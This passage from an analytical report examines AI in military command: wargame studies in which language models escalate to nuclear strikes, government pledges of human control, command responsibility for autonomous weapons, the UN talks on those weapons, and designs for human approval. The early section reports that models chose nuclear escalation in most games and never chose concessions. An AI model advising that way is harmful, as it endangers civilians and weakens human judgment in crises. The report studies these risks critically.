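The study became famous for its 95% figure, which Payne describes as tactical nuclear use. The real rate may be a little lower. The figure seems to include every game that reached the step for a limited nuclear strike or any step above it, but two of the higher steps are threats to destroy cities, not attacks. A model that jumped straight to such a threat would be counted as having used a nuclear weapon. Payne mentions three such threats that did not bring the full consequences of nuclear war, which presumably means that nobody had yet used a weapon.

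The last column includes both deliberate choices and accidental escalations. Gemini chose all-out war once, by the fourth turn of a game in which intelligence reports warned of an imminent first strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a lesser choice. It had chosen a final warning in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other. In some footnotes, Payne writes that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, which contradicts his main text.

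GPT-5.2 also changed the most between the two types of game. Without a deadline, it reached the tactical level in 17% of its games and lost all four of its games against the other models. With a deadline, it reached that level every time and won six games out of eight. A model that looks restrained in a slow safety test might therefore not be restrained in a real nuclear crisis, where time is short. But Payne concedes that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. The games without deadlines were about alliances and rising powers, while those with deadlines included an expected nuclear attack and a plot to overthrow the government.

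No model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder, even when it was losing. Opponents reduced their level of violence after only 25% of nuclear moves.

One of Gemini's errors is especially relevant to advisers. Its written reasoning included the warning that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might hide a real strategic strike, but it forecast only a threat. That turn ended in all-out nuclear war. A hurried officer reading such an assessment would find the real danger described in the reasoning, followed by the wrong forecast.

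The game's rules explain much of the escalation. A side gained territory by acting at a higher level of escalation than its opponent, and enough territory won the game. The models did not see the numbers behind the escalation levels, but they could see who gained territory. Every scenario included a warning of serious losses for a leader who hesitated or backed down, and one included the words "Success requires decisive nuclear action". The game counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn, so a model could win by launching alone, whereas a real enemy would fire back.

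Payne's best reply is that the same rules produced very different play. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the alliance scenario, neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons in 40 turns. This is good evidence that the models differ, but it does not show how often any of them would choose nuclear weapons under rules that punished escalation.

### From the games to real command

Neither study had human players. Rivera and colleagues cite other research in which people were more cautious in similar games, and Payne compares his results with the fact that no country has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. Neither comparison provides a good baseline. Real leaders have families and cities to lose, so we cannot infer from their record what they would do in Payne's game, where escalating was the way to win.

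In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models more directly with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. Payne writes that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. The researchers themselves, as quoted in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), wrote more cautiously that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and changed significantly with the scenario.

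Two newer papers, both from August, have widened the range of tests. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* points out that Payne's games were all in English, and asks whether prompts in other languages, such as Japanese, bring out more restraint. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) adds scenarios about the spread of nuclear weapons and arms control.

Simulations like these can show that a model's restraint depends on how someone describes the crisis, and that two models may give opposite advice on the same facts. Both findings are relevant to anyone buying decision-support software. The simulations can't be used to estimate the odds of a nuclear war, because no government is known to let a language model decide whether to start one, and Payne himself writes that nobody proposes doing so.

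Rivera and colleagues think models are more likely to advise on decisions than to make them, and worry that officers would carry out a model's proposals with "minimal deliberation". Testing this would require human participants: researchers could give officers the same crisis with and without a model's advice and see whether their decisions changed. Horowitz and Kahn ran a roughly similar experiment on the general public, using aircraft identification. The results of a nuclear version might even favour using the model, if its advice reminded frightened officers of the case for waiting.

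### What governments have promised

Governments have so far dealt with the risk mainly by promising that humans will stay in control. The promises cover different things.

| Text | What it reserves for humans | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing the President's decisions to start or end nuclear use | Policy statement of the Biden administration |
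| US–China statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Matching sentences in two official summaries |
| General Assembly resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Control over nuclear command systems | Not binding |
| Trump–Xi understanding, November 2026 | Involvement in military decisions; no autonomy in major military actions | Spoken account by a US official |

McGuire told ChinaTalk that when he suggested a pledge of human control in 2021, Pentagon officials found the idea weird, and that it got into the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review almost because they had "bigger fish to fry". Britain and France adopted versions of it later in 2022. The important word in the American pledge is "informing", which extends the promise from the launch decision to warning and assessment. But the review does not specify which actions are critical or how much the human has to do. DiNapoli objects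 more generally that "human in the loop" sets no minimum quality for the human's involvement.

The statement that Presidents Biden and Xi made in Lima in November 2024 is narrower. The White House said they had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and China's summary said much the same, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control in Biden's White House, would not call it an agreement but counts it as a win, because China had long resisted nuclear arms talks. A country could keep this promise while software handled every step before the decision. By the usual accounts, even the Soviet Perimeter system would have complied, since a few duty officers made the final decision.

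Resolution 80/23 is broader. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* describes it as a call for exclusively human control over nuclear command systems and a ban on strikes that AI starts by itself. It reports that no nuclear-armed state supported the resolution and that these states objected to vague language that could restrict military development. Pravda.Ru is a weak source, and "did not support" could mean a vote against or an abstention. Still, the reported objection is plausible, because a promise about the launch decision requires these states to give up almost nothing, while a rule about whole command systems might cover the warning and communications software they are now building.

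The same article, relaying the South China Morning Post, says that the United States, China and Russia discussed human control of nuclear weapons on the sidelines of the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November 2026. Published accounts of the summit's outcome cover only Trump and Xi. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who told CNBC the two had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". China's official news agency reported that Xi had called on both countries to keep AI under human control.

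VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the understanding. "SI", short for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI. Neither government has publicly explained how the understanding would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

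As Bessent describes it, the new understanding covers far more than the 2024 statement but is vaguer. "Involved" could mean anything from approving every shot to switching a system on in the morning. Bessent's quoted words don't mention nuclear weapons, so the 2024 sentence is still the clearer promise about them. Monitoring would be difficult in any case, because the satellites that count missile silos cannot show which program filters the radar data in a bunker.

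Trump and Xi agreed in September to create a hotline for urgent messages about AI incidents and left the details for the summit, according to the AFP report in Khaleej Times, *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026). If faulty software led one side to put its forces on alert, a quick explanation over the hotline might do more good than a general pledge.

### The rescission of NSM-25

In October 2024 President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) on AI in national security. An accompanying White House framework turned the promise of 2022 into a more specific instruction. It barred agencies from using AI with the intention of removing a human "in the loop" from actions critical to informing or executing the President's nuclear decisions. Because the rule depended on intention, a program that left an officer with nothing to do but agree might not have broken it if nobody had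 meant to remove the officer.

In June 2026 NSPM-11, President Trump's memorandum on AI, rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The framework was the main guidance associated with NSM-25, so NSPM-11 almost certainly ended the prohibition too. What remains is different for each half of the prohibition.

Sole authority and the two-person rule support the part about executing a decision, and neither depends on NSM-25. Congress also declared in the defence act for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a President's nuclear decision requires positive human action. A President cannot rescind an act of Congress, though a declaration of policy is weaker than a prohibition.

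The half of the pledge about informing a decision is much less secure. Rescinding NSM-25 did not cancel the 2022 sentence, which is in a separate document, but a new administration can drop its predecessor's policy at any time. NSPM-11 calls for controllable AI, but that is a poor substitute for a person who checks a missile warning before it reaches the President, because there may be no time to correct a mistake afterwards.

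It is harder to establish whether the administration has issued a specific replacement, because much nuclear guidance is classified and a new prohibition could exist without the public knowing. Treasury Secretary Bessent's remarks in a television interview suggest that the administration still accepts the general principle, but they are not instructions to anyone in the nuclear chain of command.

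### The Senate's launch clause

The Senate committee's draft defence bill would restore part of the bar by law. According to Liang, it would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties proposed a similar ban in 2023. If Congress passes the clause, no President could remove it by memorandum.

The clause is close to the line McGuire draws. It does not restrict the use of AI in warning, assessment or the drafting of options. Liang notes that the committee left out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in June. Under the clause, software could rate the warning, pick the targets and rank the responses, as long as a person gave the order.

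A ban on AI that informs the decision would be much harder to write. A program that wrongly reports sunlight as a missile does the same kind of work as one that detects a broken sensor, so a ban would probably remove both.

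## Command responsibility in law and the UN talks on autonomous weapons

Approval rules determine who must agree to an attack beforehand. If the attack turns out to be unlawful, prosecutors must determine whom they can hold liable. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, this can include a commander who neither fired the weapon nor ordered the crime. The doctrine assumes that the commander's subordinates are people, and diplomats at the UN talks in Geneva have argued for more than a decade about what should happen when a machine picks the target.

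### What a prosecutor must prove

Two treaties set out the doctrine. Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions, obliges commanders to prevent, suppress and report breaches by their subordinates (Article 87). They are liable if they knew of a breach, or had information that should have told them of it, and did not take all feasible measures (Article 86). The Rome Statute of 1998, which created the International Criminal Court (ICC), has a fuller version in Article 28. To convict a military commander, the prosecutor must prove four things:

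1. Forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime that the Court can try.
2. The commander knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that they were committing it or about to.
3. The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish the crime, or to report it to the authorities.
4. The crime resulted from the commander's failure to control the forces properly.

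Effective control means a real ability to prevent or punish crimes, so a formal title alone is not enough. The "should have known" standard, which lawyers call constructive knowledge, stops commanders from escaping liability by not asking questions. Miller explains in *Command Responsibility* (2021) that commanders must seek out reasonably available information and cannot rely on assurances they should have known were unreliable.

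The doctrine also applies to civilian superiors such as defence ministers, but Article 28 makes them harder to convict. The prosecutor must show that they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

The United States has not ratified the Protocol, though it accepts many of its provisions. The United States, Russia, China and Israel are not members of the ICC, which can try their nationals only in limited circumstances, such as for crimes committed on a member's territory.

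### The Bemba appeal

The best-known case on the third element is that of Jean-Pierre Bemba, who led a Congolese rebel movement. In October 2002 he sent about 1,500 fighters into the neighbouring Central African Republic to help its president resist a coup. Over the following months they murdered and raped civilians and looted their homes. Bemba spent most of that time in Congo. In 2016 the ICC's trial judges convicted him and sentenced him to 18 years in prison. They found that he could communicate with his commanders in the field, that he knew of the crimes, and that his response was far too weak. He had set up some inquiries, warned his troops in a speech and put a few soldiers on trial for minor looting.

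In June 2018 the Appeals Chamber acquitted him by three votes to two. The majority held that the trial judges had convicted him partly of crimes outside the charges and had wrongly assessed the measures he took. It said that a commander does not have to take every conceivable step, and that judges must consider what was possible at the time. It also found that the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulty of investigating soldiers in a foreign country. The two dissenting judges would have upheld the conviction.

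The Bemba ruling could help commanders whose weapons operate far away. A commander who sends a drone beyond radio range can do little about it afterwards, just as Bemba could do less from Congo than if he had been with his troops. But commanders can take most of the reasonable measures for a drone before launch, such as reading the test results and choosing the area. They also choose whether to send it where nobody can recall it.

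### A machine cannot commit the crime

Command responsibility applies only when subordinates have committed crimes, as Bemba's fighters had. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a lorry for a rocket launcher has not committed a crime. The ICC can try only human beings, and most war crimes require intent or knowledge, which software does not have in any sense a court would recognise. The soldier who launched the weapon, honestly expecting it to attack rocket launchers, has not committed a war crime either. So the commander, however careless, cannot be liable under command responsibility, because no subordinate has committed a crime.

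The doctrine still works when a human subordinate uses the machine to commit a crime. If an operator deliberately draws a drone's search area around a refugee camp and the commander ignores it, the case is much like one in which soldiers attacked the camp with rifles.

Human targeting can leave the same gap in command responsibility. According to the anonymous officials, several people each made a small mistake in the Minab school strike. Carelessness by an analyst is not normally a war crime, so on that account a prosecutor would have had no subordinate's crime to start from. The UN mission's finding that the failure went beyond negligence would change this. When a human chooses the target, investigators can at least ask what that person knew, which they can't do with an autonomous weapon because nobody chose the particular target.

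### One strike on a road

An invented case makes it easier to compare the proposed solutions. A colonel tells an operator to send a drone along a stretch of road for two hours. The drone carries several missiles and attacks any enemy rocket launcher it finds, without asking for approval. According to a test report the colonel has read, the drone mistakes about 1 lorry in 100 for a launcher. Two weeks earlier, a drone of the same type hit a milk lorry in another sector, but headquarters did not tell the colonel. Her drone attacks a lorry carrying farm workers and kills nine of them.

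How far she should have expected this depends on the traffic. If each lorry is a separate chance of a mistake, the probability of at least one wrong match is:

Quiet road, 5 lorries: 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 5%

Busy road, 200 lorries: 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that truly autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap, in which nobody could fairly answer for a war crime the weapon commits. The programmers cannot foresee what a machine that learns and chooses for itself will do. The commander who orders its use does not control which target it picks. Punishing the machine would be meaningless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow holds that fighting a war justly requires someone to be responsible for the deaths, so he concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

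His argument is strongest for a machine that behaves in ways its makers cannot predict. The colonel's drone only compares vehicles with a stored profile, and she knew its error rate. On the busy road, it seems fair to blame her for taking a large, known risk with other people's lives. On the quiet road there may be nobody to blame, but that can also happen with ordinary weapons, such as a guided bomb with a hidden fault.

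Matthew Miller, a US Army lawyer, starts from the fact that commanders have never controlled every shot. He would define "meaningful human control", a phrase that campaigners and many diplomats use, as the control a commander needs to command responsibly. The weapon's design must let commanders understand its abilities and limits and explain them to their troops. Commanders must also be able to restrict at least where and when it operates, and to find out why it did something unexpected.

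In Miller's example of a weapon that targets tanks, a commander worried about false matches keeps it away from towns, picks hours with little traffic and sets up roadblocks. If she uses it closer to a town, she may need to mark areas it cannot fire into or have a human supervise it. But if tests showed the weapon made far fewer false matches than people do, Miller thinks the commander could use it with few restrictions and might even choose it to protect civilians.

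Under Miller's model, whoever at headquarters failed to pass on the report about the milk lorry would probably be the first person at fault for the lorry strike. The colonel would also be liable if she should have asked about earlier accidents, or if she chose the busy road. Miller accepts that nobody is liable for a failure nobody could have foreseen, but says this can happen only once. After that, commanders must investigate and act, or they become liable themselves.

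"Only once" is too optimistic because engineers keep changing the software, and each version can fail in a new way. If the next version attacks a school bus, lawyers could dispute whether that is the same failure as the attack on the milk lorry. A warning also has to reach the next commander. In 2003, the warning from the Patriot battery in Jordan never reached the crews in Kuwait.

Miller also does not explain who committed the underlying crime. He writes that a commander may be criminally liable for failing to prevent a weapon's inappropriate use of force, but Article 28 requires a crime by the commander's forces. His model makes more sense as a standard for weapon design and military discipline, since armies can punish an officer for neglecting a duty even if nobody under her committed a crime.

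A prosecutor could instead hold the colonel directly liable for her own decision to launch. This seems the most natural approach, because it treats her like an officer who orders artillery fire. The difficulty is proving what she knew. Under the Rome Statute, attacking civilians is a war crime only if the attacker intended it, and launching a disproportionate attack is a crime only if the attacker knew that the civilian harm would be clearly excessive. The Statute's general rule on intent includes consequences that a person knows will follow "in the ordinary course of events". An 87% chance is close to that but may not be enough. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient intent for attacks on civilians, and under that standard the busy road case would be much easier to prosecute.

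**State responsibility.** The colonel's government may be responsible under international law even if no court can convict anyone. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* quotes a 2022 report in which the experts at the UN talks agreed that every internationally wrongful act of a state, including one involving these weapons, "entails international responsibility of that State". The government would owe reparation if the attack broke the law, for example because the colonel had not checked the target properly. But the families may find no court that will hear their case, and a payment by the treasury does little to deter a careless officer. The law professor Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", which would make states pay for serious harm caused by such weapons even when no individual is criminally to blame.

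| Approach | Who answers: quiet road | Who answers: busy road |
|---|---|---|
| Command responsibility as it stands | Nobody, because no subordinate committed a crime | Nobody, for the same reason |
| Sparrow | Nobody could fairly answer, if the drone were truly autonomous | The same, though the colonel's knowledge of the risk counts against his view |
| Miller | Whoever held back the report; the colonel if she should have asked | Both |
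| Direct liability | Probably nobody | The colonel, if the court accepts recklessness or treats 87% as knowledge |
| State responsibility | The state, if the colonel skipped a feasible check | The state, very probably |

### The duty to verify a target

The last two approaches depend heavily on what the colonel had to check. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, anyone who plans an attack or decides to launch it must do "everything feasible" to check that the target is military. Feasible means practicable in the circumstances, given both military and humanitarian needs. An honest mistake after a proper effort is therefore not a breach.

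Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, examines what this duty requires when a machine selects the target. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, divides verification into four steps:

1. Gather information about the possible target.
2. Assess how reliable the information is.
3. Decide whether the target legally counts as a military objective.
4. Confirm that the person or object about to be attacked is the one that the earlier steps were about. Sari calls this individuation.

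The duty applies to the particular object, not just its category. Rocket launchers are lawful targets, but a given vehicle on the road may not be a rocket launcher. The surrounding area does not settle whether an object is a lawful target either. In the appeal of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general who besieged Sarajevo, the judges refused to accept that the character of the zones made attacks there lawful. The same reasoning applies to the school at Minab, regardless of what stood around it.

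The duty also continues until the attack. Sari cites the Danish and Norwegian military manuals, which require forces to keep reassessing a target after putting it on an approved list. The Danish manual calls for several types of evidence, preferably independent of one another. A years-old database entry would not meet this standard if a recent image was available and someone had time to look at it.

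When the colonel launches her drone, she can decide that rocket launchers are lawful targets, but she can't confirm that a particular vehicle is one because the drone hasn't found any yet. Sari concludes that nobody can finish verifying the target at activation, and that the machine carries out part of the verification duty afterwards.

How much it carries out depends on the weapon. The Israeli Harpy circles over an area, compares radar signals with a library of hostile radars and dives on a match. The signal it detects is what defines the category of target, so there is little room for interpretation. Sari's second example is based on the SPICE-250, an Israeli bomb that can recognise targets in camera images. He imagines it searching an area for several kinds of target and choosing among those it finds. It would rely on visual features that are only proxies for what matters legally, so its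 reliability would depend on how well they match, a weakness it shares with the colonel's drone.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, says instead that humans must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate this to a machine. Since no human intervenes after an autonomous weapon is activated, the person who activates it must assess in advance every strike it might make in the area and period in which it operates. Sari replies that nobody can classify a target before it has been found, so if only humans may make these legal decisions, every autonomous weapon is unlawful. Some scholars accept this conclusion, but the ICRC and most states do not. Sari would therefore drop the rule that only humans may make these decisions.

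His criticism is convincing if verification means checking a particular object. The ICRC could answer that it is asking the user to make sure in advance that anything the weapon could attack within its limits will be a lawful target. That might be possible for a Harpy over an empty stretch of sea, but not for the drone on the busy road.

Sari still thinks a human check is required where people could feasibly do it better than the machine. But if waiting for that check would lose nearly all the military advantage, he thinks the law permits delegating verification entirely to a capable enough system. This is a serious legal argument for fast, delegated decisions, though it depends on how well the machine actually performs.

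Commanders must also weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain. This requires a known target too, so some of the weighing has to happen after launch. Sari sees three ways to do it:

- The weapon sends its data to a human, who decides. This is slow and needs a working link.
- The weapon does the weighing itself. There is near-universal agreement that current AI cannot.
- The weapon breaks off whenever civilians may be at risk. This demands less of the software but makes the weapon much less useful. On the busy road, it would mean leaving alone almost any launcher with a lorry nearby.

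States disagree on how certain an attacker must be that a target is lawful. Norway requires that it be more likely than not, France and Spain require "reasonable certainty", and the United States requires an honest, good-faith belief. Soldiers can apply these standards by judgment, but engineers have to turn them into a number before the weapon is used. Under Norway's standard, 51% would be enough. Sari argues against any single threshold because the right level depends on the military gain and the danger of a mistake. That is sensible for a human who can assess both, but someone must still choose a machine's settings, and that choice affects every attack it makes.

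### Negotiations on human control

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Informal expert meetings began in 2014, and a formal Group of Governmental Experts took over in 2017.

In 2019 the group adopted eleven guiding principles. One of them is that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), the group's December working draft, repeats this and tells states to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias".

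The principle was easy to accept because it settles little. It rules out blaming the computer, but does not identify the human who must answer for an attack or require that this person could have approved or stopped it. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that accountability is meaningful only if humans have meaningful control over the weapon. Sparrow similarly argues that it is unfair to blame people for something they did not control.

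Delegations have proposed several ways to describe the human role:

| Wording | Supporters | What it requires | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Meaningful human control" | Campaigners and many states | Human control over the use of force | Supporters disagree on how direct the control must be |
| "Context-appropriate human judgment and control" | Many states; used in the working draft | A level of control that varies with the weapon and its surroundings | Does not specify which tasks humans must keep |
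| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | United States | Weapons that allow commanders and operators to exercise judgment | Each state decides what is appropriate |
| "Good faith human judgement and care" | United States, March 2026 | An honest and careful decision | Does not require any power to intervene |

An American delegate said in 2019 that "meaningful human control" "obscures rather than clarifies" the real problems, as Miller reports. In his view, what matters is that machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) identifies three arguments that the United States makes repeatedly:

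- **Existing law already requires human judgment where it matters.** Article 57 does require verification, but the dispute between Sari and the ICRC shows that lawyers do not agree on whether a human must do it.
- **A fixed standard would handicap forces against enemies who ignore it.** This is a reasonable objection to a rule that a person must approve every shot. It is weaker against "context-appropriate" control, which allows less human involvement when a missile is seconds away, and the draft expressly did not demand constant direct control.
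- **Accountability stays with people anyway.** As a principle this is right, but it does not supply the subordinate's crime that command responsibility needs.

The institute's article also says that the Pentagon's policy requires commanders and operators to be able to override a weapon when necessary. Directive 3000.09 does not guarantee this for weapons without a supervising operator.

Delegations disagreed almost as much about the definition of an autonomous weapon. The draft of June 2026 covered weapons that can "identify, select, and engage" a target without intervention by a human operating them. According to Sari, some delegations worried that a weapon would fall outside the rules if a human performed just one of these functions, even by rubber-stamping the machine's choices. Others feared that a broader definition would cover homing missiles that armies already use lawfully. The first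 concern was reasonable, because an army could add a 20-second approval to an armed drone and then claim that the rules did not apply to it.

### The September report

The experts' chairman says in a UN transcript that they adopted the final report on 4 September 2026, while Reuters and Human Rights Watch say the talks ended in the early hours of 5 September. The text is not binding. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), it describes what an autonomous weapon is, affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgment, and restricts weapons that cannot comply.

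Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on changes that weakened the draft. The final version no longer refers to ethics or to the design and development of weapons. It also leaves out predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, which the ICRC (2026) had praised in the draft.

Cutting explainability and traceability is especially hard to defend if accountability is supposed to stay with humans. Miller, who mostly shares the American view of control, considers explainable AI essential because without it, investigators cannot find out why a weapon made an unforeseen decision. In the lorry case, they might never learn whether the drone had the same fault as the one that hit the milk lorry.

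Some states accepted the wording on control only because they read it narrowly. In another UN transcript, Türkiye says the references to control and judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control.

### The November Review Conference

By then, support for a treaty had grown quickly. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 of the 128 parties to the CCW. In October 2026, 163 states backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly. Midway through the Review Conference in November, the number of states supporting a treaty had reached 98, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous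 weapons*.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked the conference to start negotiating a binding agreement. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russian objections over procedure led to the cancellation of several formal meetings, and that the final session ran past 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

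Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* says that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the agreed word was "elaborate". The compromise gives the experts two more years, until 2028, to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding.

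Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". The new mandate goes further than the old one, which asked only for "elements of an instrument" and other possible measures. But the states that blocked negotiations this year can also block a binding text in 2028.

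Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it outside the CCW, as governments did for the bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. A majority could then adopt it without Russian or American consent. But it would bind only the states that joined, and the United States, Russia and China have joined neither ban. Staying in the CCW keeps the main military powers in the negotiations but limits the text to what they are willing to accept.

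The content of a treaty is as uncertain as its legal force. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, as well as those that target people directly. It would allow the rest to attack only things that are military by nature. Under these rules, the colonel could still send a drone after rocket launchers on the quiet road, but she would struggle to justify using it on the busy one.

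## Proposals to build approval and stopping into military systems

A treaty might require human control of weapons, but someone would still have to design systems that allow it, which several recent proposals try to do. Most are based on the premise that nobody will have time to think during a fast attack, so they either require people to decide beforehand or limit what a machine can do until someone has decided.

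### Orders signed in advance

In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt proposes that commanders sign an "advance control directive" before sending out an autonomous system that nobody will be able to supervise. The directive would set out what the system may and may not do. It resembles an advance care directive, which tells doctors what treatment to give or withhold if a patient later becomes unable to decide. Devitt has both very fast and very slow machines in mind, because people cannot follow a cyber defence that acts in a fraction of a second or stay alert while an undersea surveillance drone slowly crosses an ocean.

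The process would work roughly like this:

1. Staff gather information about their own forces, the enemy, the terrain and the weather, and build a simulation of the operation.
2. The commander works through scenarios with lawyers, engineers and other specialists. They slow the simulation down for a fast machine and speed it up for a slow one.
3. They decide which actions to permit and what conditions must trigger each one.
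4. The commander signs the directive. More senior commanders must understand its main points and accept ultimate responsibility for the deployment.
5. The machine compares its sensor data with the scenarios in the directive, acts within its limits and hands over a record when contact resumes.

The directive preserves an unhurried decision by a named person. It is a more careful form of predelegation than declaring a force hostile, because it also covers the machine's weaknesses, the commander's attitude to risk and which functions the manufacturer is responsible for. It also requires commanders to decide about inaction. Devitt asks, for example, whether an autonomous vessel should give away its position to help people on a stranded boat.

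The main weakness is that events may not match the plan. Devitt concedes that care directives have a poor record after more than 40 years. Much research finds no link between them and the outcomes that matter, because illnesses change quickly and patients can't discuss every possibility in advance. War is hardly more predictable. She answers that commanders can restrict a machine to functions they can plan for, and that a machine will not depart from what was agreed. Restricting the machine is a good answer for a torpedo sent to disable one ship. Keeping to the agreement can help, but it also means the machine may attack after the reason for attacking has gone.

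Misleading information can invalidate a care directive, and Devitt argues that a commander who receives only some of the facts has not made a free decision either. In the invented lorry case, the colonel could have signed a thorough directive without knowing about the earlier accident. Later directives might also get less thought than the first. Devitt expects armed forces to build a library of documents they can update, which would save a lot of work but also make it easy to sign last month's directive with a new date.

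### Command by intent

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) shares Devitt's title but proposes a looser arrangement. It would extend mission command to machines, with the commander setting the purpose and limits and the machine choosing the method. The machine may also delegate parts of the mission to other machines.

Their example is a fictional evacuation in which an uncrewed ground vehicle has to take an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. It offers three routes, and the commander chooses one that runs partly under trees. The commander tells it to put concealment before speed and, if a change of route adds more than 5% to the journey time, to "notify me with a recommendation". When the vehicle raises too much dust, it slows down, which adds 2–3%, and simply reports this. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour adds 7%. The vehicle reports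 the problem, but the message does not get through, so it takes the detour. The commander approves the detour when the vehicle is already partway round.

Hepworth and colleagues present this as a success, and most people would want a human driver to do the same. The arrangement preserves the commander's purpose without constant questions. But the 5% limit stopped holding as soon as nobody could enforce it. The order was also ambiguous, because "notify me" does not clearly mean "wait for my answer". Specialists left that gap in an example they wrote themselves, so officers writing orders under fire will leave bigger ones.

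The late approval still had some value here because the vehicle could have turned round if the commander had said no, but a refusal after a weapon has fired cannot undo the shot.

Devitt makes a good historical argument for giving intent instead of detailed instructions, citing the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British. But human subordinates can fill the gaps in an order because they share training and a culture with their commander. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust, a principle of mission command, does not apply to machines. Designers would have to build in equivalent constraints, and commanders would need realistic training with each machine to learn how it interprets their orders.

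### Recommendations that cannot carry themselves out

In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) propose a design in which the AI may produce summaries, warnings or options, but its output cannot trigger an attack or any other action. Software under the state's control checks each output against the state's own rules and sends ambiguous or high-consequence cases to more senior reviewers. Only an authorised person can then turn a recommendation into an order. Wei and Shu were responding to the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, so their design also makes a model easy to replace if its supplier withdraws it.

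This keeps a human in the loop but takes time and senior officers' attention. If one in ten of the 1,000 targets on the first day in Iran had gone to senior review, at half an hour each, the reviews would have taken 50 hours. In missile defence, where an operator may have 12 seconds, the design would amount to leaving the system in manual mode.

Sending ambiguous cases upwards also doesn't catch confident mistakes. The Patriot crews in 2003 saw a definite missile symbol, and the American database plainly listed the Minab school as a military site. Software would probably not have marked either case as ambiguous. The rule about high-consequence cases might have caught both, but nearly every attack has serious consequences, so applying the rule strictly would send almost everything to the senior reviewers.

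Designers also have to decide what happens when the AI is unavailable. A system that refuses to act "fails closed". Wei and Shu think this may be safer than carrying on without the usual checks, but brittle unless the forces have another model or a fallback method. Planning staff who have forgotten how to build a target list by hand may have no fallback.

### Permits that can only get narrower

In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) deal with machines that pass orders to other machines. Their design, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), covers AI in business and government as well as defence. Each machine would carry a credential, a digitally signed permit that shows whose authority it acts under and what it may do. A machine could issue permits to those below it, but could not allow them to do anything its own permit doesn't cover.

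For example, a commander might permit a lead drone to attack rocket launchers in a 10 km square for two hours. The lead drone may assign one corner of the square to another drone for 30 minutes. It cannot add lorries to the list of targets or extend the time. If the commander revokes the lead drone's permit, every permit derived from it becomes invalid too.

The commander's limits therefore remain in force however many machines the order passes through. Blycha and colleagues apply the same principle to software that learns from officers' past decisions. The software may add restrictions or request another approval, but it can't relax anything by itself.

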